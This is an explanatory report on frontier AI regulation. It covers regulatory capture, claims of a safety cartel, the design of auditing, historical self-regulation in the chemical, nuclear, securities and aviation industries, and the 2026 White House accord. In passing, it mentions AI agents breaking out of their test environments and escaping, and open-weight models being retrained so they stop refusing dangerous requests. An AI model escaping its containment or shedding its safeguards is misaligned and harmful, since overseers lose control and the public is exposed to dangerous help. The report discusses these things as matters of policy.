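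### How well the theories fit

The AI industry's members and investors spent over $100 million on opposing sides. If Stigler's theory applied neatly, they would have campaigned together for limits on entry. Some companies have asked for something close to an entry control. Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models in 2023, and Anthropic wants an agency that can block a release. Meta rejects that kind of review, and Leading the Future's donors include some of the largest investors in AI. Stigler would expect opponents with this much at stake, but they have prevented the industry from acting as a bloc.

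Salop and Scheffman's account fits better, because it concerns companies that compete within one industry. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest in SaferAI's assessment, asks for strict rules. Meta asks for far fewer, and according to the study by Wang and colleagues, it had published no evidence of protecting its models' weights. A rule costs a company less when the company already does much of what the rule requires, and such companies tend to support more rules.

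Sincere concern would produce the same pattern, though, since a company that worries about catastrophes will both adopt precautions and want them in law. A company's position on rules that would burden it more than its rivals helps distinguish the two motives. OpenAI wants frontier rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs. Anthropic has raised its suggested revenue threshold and wants larger companies to pay larger penalties. These positions are the opposite of what a company would ask for if it mainly wanted to burden small rivals.

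Supporting an exemption for start-ups is only moderately strong evidence of good faith, because neither company loses much by exempting those that can't take its customers. Each company's attitude to rivals that can take its customers is more revealing, and the critics' best arguments are about that attitude.

### The charge of a safety cartel

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, is one such rival. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in September 2026 that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be left in charge of making AI safe (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Amodei had asked the government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that companies could work together on safety, and Gomez said the request should raise red flags. Cohere also published a post called *Who gets to define the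 rules for AI*, which Pielemeier and colleagues cite as an example of pushback from competitors.

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, fears that companies could "form a safety cartel". He says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of their safety concerns are genuine, but that they also have commercial worries because their lead over cheaper competitors is vulnerable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that slowing frontier AI development would massively benefit Anthropic at the expense of newcomers.

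A slowdown can resemble a cartel. Suppose five companies each spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up with one another. If all five agree to spend $5 billion instead, their ranking may not change and together they save $25 billion a year, but customers wait longer for better models. The companies would have a reason to like this agreement even if it made nobody safer, so their support is poor evidence that it improves safety. A slowdown could still be worth the wait if it prevented a catastrophe.

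Gomez and von Thun still see a role for government. Gomez wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry, and von Thun cites the EU's AI Act as a better model. They object mainly to rules that companies write for themselves, so their argument counts against voluntary pacts more than against targeted laws. Cohere too has commercial interests, and would benefit if its larger competitors couldn't cooperate.

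Public rules can also favour incumbents. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, however, that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It warns more broadly that universities, doctors, lawyers and media companies might also try to use a central regulator to keep AI out of their markets.

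### Are safety rules aimed at open-weight models?

Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. A customer can run an open-weight model on its own computers, often for less than a subscription costs. Many of these models come from China, and in July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds it suspicious that companies began to call for a slowdown just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. She thinks they have both safety and commercial concerns.

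The danger is real, since anyone who downloads such a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this training doesn't make a model more capable but does make it answer questions it would otherwise decline. Supporters say the altered models help security researchers, but Flick thinks the harm from making them public outweighs that benefit.

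The largest companies also disagree about open weights. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere signed an open letter supporting them, and that Anthropic did not. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he raised concerns about safeguards and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", in which developers use an American model's answers to train their own. Lehane says that frontier rules shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost and not at the frontier. That may reassure people who worry about open models, though cheap models can take OpenAI's customers without being at the frontier.

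The truck limits in Texas suggest checking whether a rule's restrictions depend on how dangerous a model is or on whom it competes with. A law that gave every model the same test for dangerous abilities would pass this check, but not if it exempted closed models. A duty to withdraw a dangerous model after release is harder to classify. A developer can't recall published weights, which makes an open model more dangerous and also turns the duty into a ban on releasing one. Legislators could reasonably impose it on models that can help people make biological weapons, but would have a much weaker case for a model that only writes code more cheaply.

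### Capture can also mean weak rules

Rules that protect incumbents are only one possible result of industry influence. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study with links to the RAND research organisation. The experts were mainly concerned that influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasise certain goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control over information.

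These interviews record what experts worried about in 2024 and don't measure how often those worries come true. But the concern fits what happened to SB 53, whose author removed audits and cut the maximum fine to answer opponents' objections. A company can benefit from a weak law, especially if the law makes stricter rules seem unnecessary.

Regulators also depend on companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know much less than the industry. Officials then ask experts for advice, and many of those experts work for the companies. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* objects that industry set, or helped to set, many of the standards at the British and American AI safety institutes, and names Scale AI, which sells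 data and testing services, as one of the companies involved.

### Design choices that make protection more or less likely

A licence to develop AI carries the most obvious risk, because it gives officials the power to keep out new competitors, as Stigler saw in trucking. The state laws don't require one, and the FRONTIER Act would license assessors, not developers. The Act's heaviest duties would fall only on the very largest companies, so they would pay more than their smaller rivals, the reverse of what Salop and Scheffman's strategy depends on.

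The assessors could still become a bottleneck. Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A similar shortage of AI assessors might delay a growing company for most of a year when it first needs one, while older competitors already have assessors who know their systems. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, review the assessor market every year, including its capacity, barriers to entry and the assessors' independence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes outside verification, supports the bill because assessors would compete and could lose their licences for bad work.

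Competition among assessors may favor lenient ones if developers choose and pay them. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture could lose about $200 million a year by displeasing the company it evaluates. Pielemeier and colleagues say that Anthropic's policy proposal includes random assignment of assessors. Assessors would then have less reason to be lenient, provided that companies couldn't refuse the one they were assigned.

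Standards can also favour incumbents in a less obvious way, by prescribing a method instead of a result. Suppose the leading company has built a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If a standard requires every developer to block 99%, a newcomer can look for a cheaper method. If the standard instead requires the leader's filter, the newcomer has to copy or license it. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends a supervised process for writing standards and a market that rewards companies for exceeding them.

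Review dates matter because a standard that was cheap for everyone may become expensive for newcomers, or the reverse. California's yearly review and the FRONTIER Act's adjustable thresholds concern which companies the law covers, not what it requires of them. An expiry date for the whole law would force legislators to check whether it still helped, but would also give incumbents another chance to lobby for changes.

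The hardest choice is how far to let companies cooperate. Agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law, for good reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that frontier labs worry that working together on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny. Lawfare argues that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies, and suggests that Congress create a safe harbour, a list of activities that companies could carry out together without breaking antitrust law. American law already has a similar exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

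Such a list could safely include test methods, reports of accidents and warnings about stolen weights, especially if smaller developers could receive them too. It shouldn't include prices or customers. Agreements to share safety information are easy to tell apart from agreements to limit competition, because companies can share a test for biological weapons without competing less.

A joint slowdown is different, because companies would be agreeing to compete less to be safer. The five companies in the earlier example would save $25 billion whether or not their slowdown was necessary. If the companies themselves decide when the slowdown starts and ends, nobody outside can be sure whether they acted for safety or to save money, and Gomez's objection is sound. A public authority could reduce that problem by making the decision itself, publishing its reasons and setting an end date, though it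 would still need information from the companies to judge how long the slowdown should last.

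## What happened in other industries that combined self-regulation with law?

Public authorities have long depended on companies for information. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers and aircraft manufacturers have all policed themselves under varying degrees of government oversight. Their results differ widely, and four conditions help explain why: how few companies there are, whether they share a reputation, whether outsiders can measure the harm, and whether an expert regulator can step in.

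### Chemicals: a programme without sanctions

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The American manufacturers' trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that required every member to adopt over 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

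The codes let each company set its own targets, much as today's AI safety frameworks do. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members. Federal law required all the plants to report their toxic releases, so the data didn't depend on the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's releases from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual releases were above or below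 the prediction.

Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. A further analysis controlled for fixed differences between companies and found no significant effect of membership. However, that estimate depends entirely on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The data therefore don't show that the programme made members cleaner, and provide only weak evidence that it made them worse.

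The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the same years, so the members' totals alone would have made the programme look successful. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a figure for similar non-members, this is weak evidence that the programme works.

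The companies that joined may have been those that found pollution hardest to reduce and would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. The pressure makes Dow more likely to join, but it doesn't directly change what its Louisiana plant releases. If plants like the one in Louisiana become dirtier than similar plants owned by non-members, the programme is a likely cause. The method fails if Dow uses the improvements it made in New Jersey at its other plants.

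An early version of their study found no reduction in pollution, and several variants of the analysis showed increases of 7–9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to plant size. The version they published in 2013 put the average increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9%. The estimate changed too much between versions to be very reliable, but neither version found that members reduced pollution.

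The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. The results for pollution and accidents may differ because routine pollution mostly harms other people, while an explosion injures a company's own staff and stops its production, so the company has good reason to learn from its peers how to prevent one. Similarly, an AI developer has more reason of its own to stop its agents escaping than to stop a customer from misusing a model.

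### What outside certification added

The association later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one of its vice-presidents said it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification, which is close to what supporters of AI audits want.

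*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants either. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Certification also had less room to reduce accidents further if the programme had already prevented many before 2005.

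These results point to a weakness in audits that check procedures rather than outcomes. An auditor who certifies a management system can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking whether its waste has fallen. An AI audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own framework has the same weakness. King's summary, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often outside checks. The certification studies suggest that outside checks may achieve little without that pressure.

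AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, so a careless one can't hide as easily. But chemical plants had to report their releases in pounds, and nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic AI risk. Without one, a programme for AI developers could fail as Responsible Care did on pollution, and researchers would be unable to show it as King and Lenox did.

AI companies' reputations are also only partly shared. After the AI break-ins of summer 2026, the European Commission questioned dozens of companies, but California sued only OpenAI. In the chemical industry, Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one company's accident did to the others grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. The body may therefore have protected companies' reputations whether or not it reduced pollution, which would give them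 less reason to pressure a careless competitor.

### Nuclear power: peers, insurers and a regulator

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the prospects of every American nuclear utility, including those with good safety records. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to the fact that one badly run plant could ruin all the others. The utilities also shared the cost of a serious accident, because federal liability law had made the plants "the effective insurers of each other", as Devanney, a blogger on nuclear policy, puts it.

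By the end of 1979, the nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants. About 20 people inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. Each inspection takes five or six weeks, including two on site, and INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies.

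INPO's president reveals every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting once a year. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it there. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site has received a 5 since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges lower premiums to plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO would probably lose that insurance.

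INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, has that authority. The two worked together at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO followed up with letters, meetings and more inspections, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the owner's restart plan, and several executives lost their jobs.

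Devanney credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with making plants safer and calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) inspectors inept. He seems to underrate the NRC, because INPO found the problems at the Peach Bottom plant but only the NRC could order it to close. King and Lenox also point to the NRC's importance, citing Rees's description of it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

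Nuclear plants did become safer. They now have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission reports that the rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But the utilities joined INPO together, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Stricter NRC rules and better equipment may explain part of the improvement. Nuclear power is the case most favourable to self-regulation, but the evidence about cause is weaker than in the chemical case.

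Self-regulation can also displace official checks. The NRC carried out 10 special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991, GAO found no sign that the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. However, in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had not issued a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO keeps its warnings secret, so the public didn't hear about the problems from either organization.

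INPO argues that if it published its reports, utilities would be less candid and would aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. If INPO is right, laws such as SB 53 that rely on publication could make AI companies less open with inspectors. That is another reason to let companies publish a summary and send the full results only to a regulator.

GAO also describes a flawed inspection of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an NRC team examined management controls in the summer of 1984. The plant's feedwater system later failed, and the NRC switched to inspections that examined the equipment itself. An AI auditor who reads a company's procedures but never tests its models could miss just as much.

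| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few companies** | No, about 1,500 | Yes, 26 utilities in 2011 | Yes |
| **Shared reputation** | Yes | Yes, and shared accident costs | Partly |
| **Measurable harm** | Yes, from required reports | Yes, from shutdowns and radiation | Only for some accidents |
| **Expert regulator behind the programme** | Not directly | Yes, with power to close a plant | New in the EU, missing in the US |

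Competition is another large difference. Nuclear utilities competed little, so their engineers could help another plant without losing customers to it. OpenAI would hardly want Anthropic engineers to spend two weeks examining its unreleased models. The oil spill commission saw a similar problem in drilling, where companies might refuse to reveal trade secrets and worry about antitrust law.

Money is less of an obstacle. INPO attracts experts by paying about what the industry pays, and its 2010 budget was $99 million. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 18 hours, at the rate it reported in May 2026.

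Both Responsible Care and INPO followed a disaster. Wildeford gives an older example, the 1911 collapse of a Pennsylvania dam, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. He warns that AI developers may not get a second chance after a large enough failure. The break-ins of 2026 did much less harm, and they can serve as a warning if companies and governments take them seriously.

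### Can the threat of a law replace the law?

Companies sometimes act before any law exists because they expect one. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models a company that bargains with a regulator while a legislature may or may not act. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose a law would make the company cut 100 tons of pollution at $1 million a ton, and has a 50% chance of passing. The company's expected cost is $50 million. A voluntary agreement would let it choose its own methods and cut pollution for $800,000 a ton, so it would agree to cut up to 62.5 tons. The regulator can expect a 50-ton cut by waiting for the law, so the two will agree on something between 50 and 62.5 tons, depending on who bargains better.

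If the law is certain to pass, the range is 100 to 125 tons, so a voluntary agreement can achieve more than the law would have. The range falls to 10 to 12.5 tons when the law has only a 10% chance of passing. President Trump's opposition to AI laws may therefore also weaken voluntary commitments, including those his administration obtained.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model citizens who want a stricter law but must pay to campaign for it. Suppose a campaign costing $30 million would secure a law requiring a company to cut pollution by 100 tons, and each ton cut is worth $1 million to the citizens. If the company does nothing, campaigning leaves them $70 million better off. If the company first cuts 70 tons voluntarily, the law would add only 30 tons, worth no more than the campaign costs. The citizens then don't campaign, and the company avoids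 the law by making 70% of the cuts it would have required. If the campaign cost $60 million, a voluntary cut of 40 tons would be enough.

In this example, citizens end up with $70 million whether or not companies forestall the law, because forestalling it saves citizens the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and his co-authors also found that toxic releases fell more in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which fits the idea that companies respond to the threat of regulation.

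But the citizens in the example know exactly how much the company has cut, while most people can't tell whether an AI company's framework does 70% of what a good law would require or 20%. A company could therefore forestall the law with a promise that achieves very little. The result also leaves out anyone who would not have joined the campaign. These people save nothing when the campaign doesn't happen, and they still suffer from the 30 tons.

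The oil spill commission describes two cases where voluntary action replaced a rule. Electric utilities that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released over a billion gallons of ash. In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute spent years persuading officials to rely on recommended practices instead of requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. The government imposed that requirement in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and almost two decades after Britain adopted the same approach.

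When a threatened law would cover a whole industry, each company is also tempted to leave self-regulation to the others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a model by Dawson and Segerson in which enough companies still self-regulate to avert the law, because a strict law would cost them more than self-regulating while others free-ride. This is more likely with five frontier developers than with 1,500 chemical companies, since each developer knows that its own failure could bring about the law. But in an AI race, the free riders may also take customers from the careful companies.

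### When companies carry out their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied plants that had committed to police themselves under an EPA policy, which reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. The study used data from 1993 to 2003 on American plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

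Segerson and Miceli model how much a company will agree to, while Short and Toffel looked at what happened afterwards, so the finding about explicit threats need not contradict the model. A company facing a penalty may promise whatever it takes to avoid it, but regular inspections continue after the promise is made. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

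AI policy mostly lacks inspection. SB 53 allows fines for broken promises but doesn't provide for inspectors. The result for poor compliers also suggests inspecting companies with poor records first. xAI, which released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, would deserve more attention than a company with a clean record. However, AI inspectors would have to work out much of what to look for, which air pollution inspectors already know.

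### Brokers who policed their own market

American securities law has let brokers regulate one another under government supervision since the 1930s, a model some people now propose for AI. For decades the main self-regulatory body was the National Association of Securities Dealers, which wrote rules for its members and could fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised it.

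In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market run by the National Association of Securities Dealers, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. Prices then moved in eighths, so avoiding the odd ones kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it.

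The association had legal powers and an expert supervisor, but outsiders had to expose the problem using public price data. Thousands of brokers belonged to the association, whereas a similar body for frontier AI might have only five important members, who could dominate it more easily. Since AI companies keep most of their test results private, an outside economist would also have much less data.

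In 2004 the SEC also tried a purely voluntary programme, which let the largest investment banks that joined assess their own risks. The banks failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The banks had their own money at stake and still misjudged a danger that nobody had recently experienced. AI developers could make the same mistake about a catastrophe that has never happened.

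### Aircraft certification before the 737 MAX crashes

In 2011 the oil spill commission praised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for letting Boeing's engineers approve technical data on its behalf, calling this "a good example" of industry and government sharing experts. Major aviation accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights rose at least tenfold, so the risk per flight fell by over 95%.

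Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

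Aviation met all four conditions. It had very few large manufacturers, passengers who would stop flying if planes kept crashing, accidents that anyone could count, and a regulator with decades of experience. But the FAA relied on Boeing to explain what it had changed, so it couldn't investigate dangers it hadn't been told about. Officials regulating AI would depend on developers even more, because they have less experience and models change faster than aircraft.

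Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and by forbidding managers to interfere with their work. The FRONTIER Act would go further by barring its assessors from working for the industry at all. But independence can make it harder to find people who understand the technology. INPO solved this by borrowing engineers from other utilities. They knew how a plant worked but did not answer to its owner. In frontier AI, many of the people with the relevant knowledge work for direct competitors of the company being assessed.

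## Why do some want less law than this, and others more?

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for outside audits, although no federal law requires them. Some people think such promises are nearly enough if officials also enforce the laws that already apply to every business. Others think even a mandatory audit achieves little unless someone outside the company can stop a dangerous release.

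### What the companies promised at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, is under 400 words long, according to The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four parts, which ask each company to have:

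- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them

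Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that the pact closely follows the 2023 approach, though the earlier commitments included neither an auditor nor a board committee. The committee could matter because directors can overrule managers who are rushing to release a model.

The accord's wording is weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Nobody can prove that a company breached a statement of belief. The last paragraph is firmer, since it says the companies "are committed to doing this". But as the National Law Review explains, the accord doesn't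 define who counts as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test. It also sets no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework".

On 3 December the companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Reuters lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
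|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor by December 31 or doesn't. Oddly, though, the auditor can be in place up to a month before the standards it is supposed to check. Each company also chooses its own auditor.

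### How a broken promise can break the law

After the signing, Trump said the companies would regulate themselves and that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, is the more relevant agency for broken promises.

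Suppose a company says on its website that an outside auditor checks its controls before every release, and then releases a model that no auditor has seen. Under the FTC's long-standing policy on deception, the agency would have to prove that the claim was likely to mislead customers who interpreted it reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC would not have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

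The first part would be easy to prove here, because the claim was specific and false. Materiality could be harder to prove: the FTC normally presumes that an explicit advertising claim is material, but a company might reply that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a one-page White House document. A bank that buys only from audited suppliers would be a useful witness against the company. The company could also say that it meant the promise at the time and later changed its plans, but that defence is weak while the promise is still on its website. A promise to develop AI "safely" is probably too vague to be false.

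If the FTC wins or the company settles, the result is usually an order that forbids further deception and often requires outside assessments for up to 20 years. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way to recover customers' money in court. Violating an order is far more expensive, at over $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. Seven years later it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement, which is 5,000 times the most California can demand for one violation of SB 53. An AI company could therefore break its first promise fairly cheaply, and in an industry that moves this quickly, a large fine for a later violation might not come for years.

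Other laws don't depend on promises. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law. She says several judges have already let such cases against AI companies proceed, and that executives can be personally liable. The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he also warns against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. Ferguson is a vice chair of Trump's task force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

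Existing law can even shut down an industry. Miners in the American West once blasted away hillsides with water jets to reach gold, until a court order effectively outlawed the practice in 1884. By then they had devastated the Sacramento Valley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026).

### The argument for leaving it there

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation. He thinks the FTC can enforce the promises, companies can adapt them as the technology changes, and auditors don't need a government licence.

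The argument that voluntary schemes can adapt faster than law is a serious one. If Congress had passed a detailed audit law in 2024, it might have required auditors to test how chatbots answer dangerous questions, and they could still have been doing that in the summer of 2026 while agents broke out of their test environments. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can ask its auditor to examine the agents the following week. Different companies can also try different kinds of audit, which is useful because nobody yet knows which kind works. An adviser to the nuclear industry's inspection body, writing in the Los Angeles Times (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, 2026), separates learning about new risks from punishing bad conduct. Companies may be better at learning about new risks among themselves, since they have the experts.

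Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission who now writes for Brookings, replies that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). He wrote of an earlier White House policy that "power does not regulate itself" (Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*).

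His objection weakens the FTC argument in particular, because consumer law can hold a company to its promises but doesn't usually make it promise more. Suppose a company hires an auditor to check only that its alarms reach the right employees. The auditor finds that they do, and the company truthfully announces that it passed an independent audit. The company may have no alarm for the most dangerous behaviour, but the FTC would struggle to show deception unless the company claimed or implied that it had one.

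A company can also withdraw its promise. If it deletes the sentence about auditors from its website and tells its customers, it misleads nobody by later making a release without an audit. Anthropic openly gave up its pledge to pause training. Nothing in the accord stops a signatory from leaving, and the FTC's power would be greatest over companies that break promises secretly. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that companies can't simply brush such codes aside, especially when calls for regulation are getting louder. He may be right, but then the accord depends on public anger lasting.

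Khan cites Meta as a warning. She says its efforts to govern itself from around 2018 seemed designed to head off scrutiny, and that jury trials later showed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. This is evidence against trusting companies, but also some evidence for relying on existing law, which exposed Meta's conduct, though almost a decade later.

### Pressure without a statute

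Londono also worries about undefined government intervention. Without a statute, a president can still ask a company to hold back a model, and the company may not feel free to refuse.

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The same month the administration took an export-control action against Anthropic's models. Congress wrote the export laws to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Those laws let the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. They also exempt the decision from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court.

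Export controls are an awkward way to make AI safer. A model that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous when the user is American, but an export rule may not cover that user. And if a company can't tell which of its online users are foreign, the rule could force it to withdraw the model from everyone. Export controls also make the voluntary review less voluntary, because a company that declines it knows the same government can restrict its sales.

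The main objection to informal pressure is that it has no public standard. Other companies can't learn from the decision what would make their own models acceptable, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on a real danger or punished a company they disliked. A favoured company with an equally dangerous model might face no pressure at all. People who want less regulation and people who want more can both object to this, though a defender could say that in an emergency an imperfect power is better than none. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, with written reasons and deadlines, would replace some of this informal pressure. Officials could still restrict a model for other reasons, such as foreign policy.

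### When the audit fails and the company releases anyway

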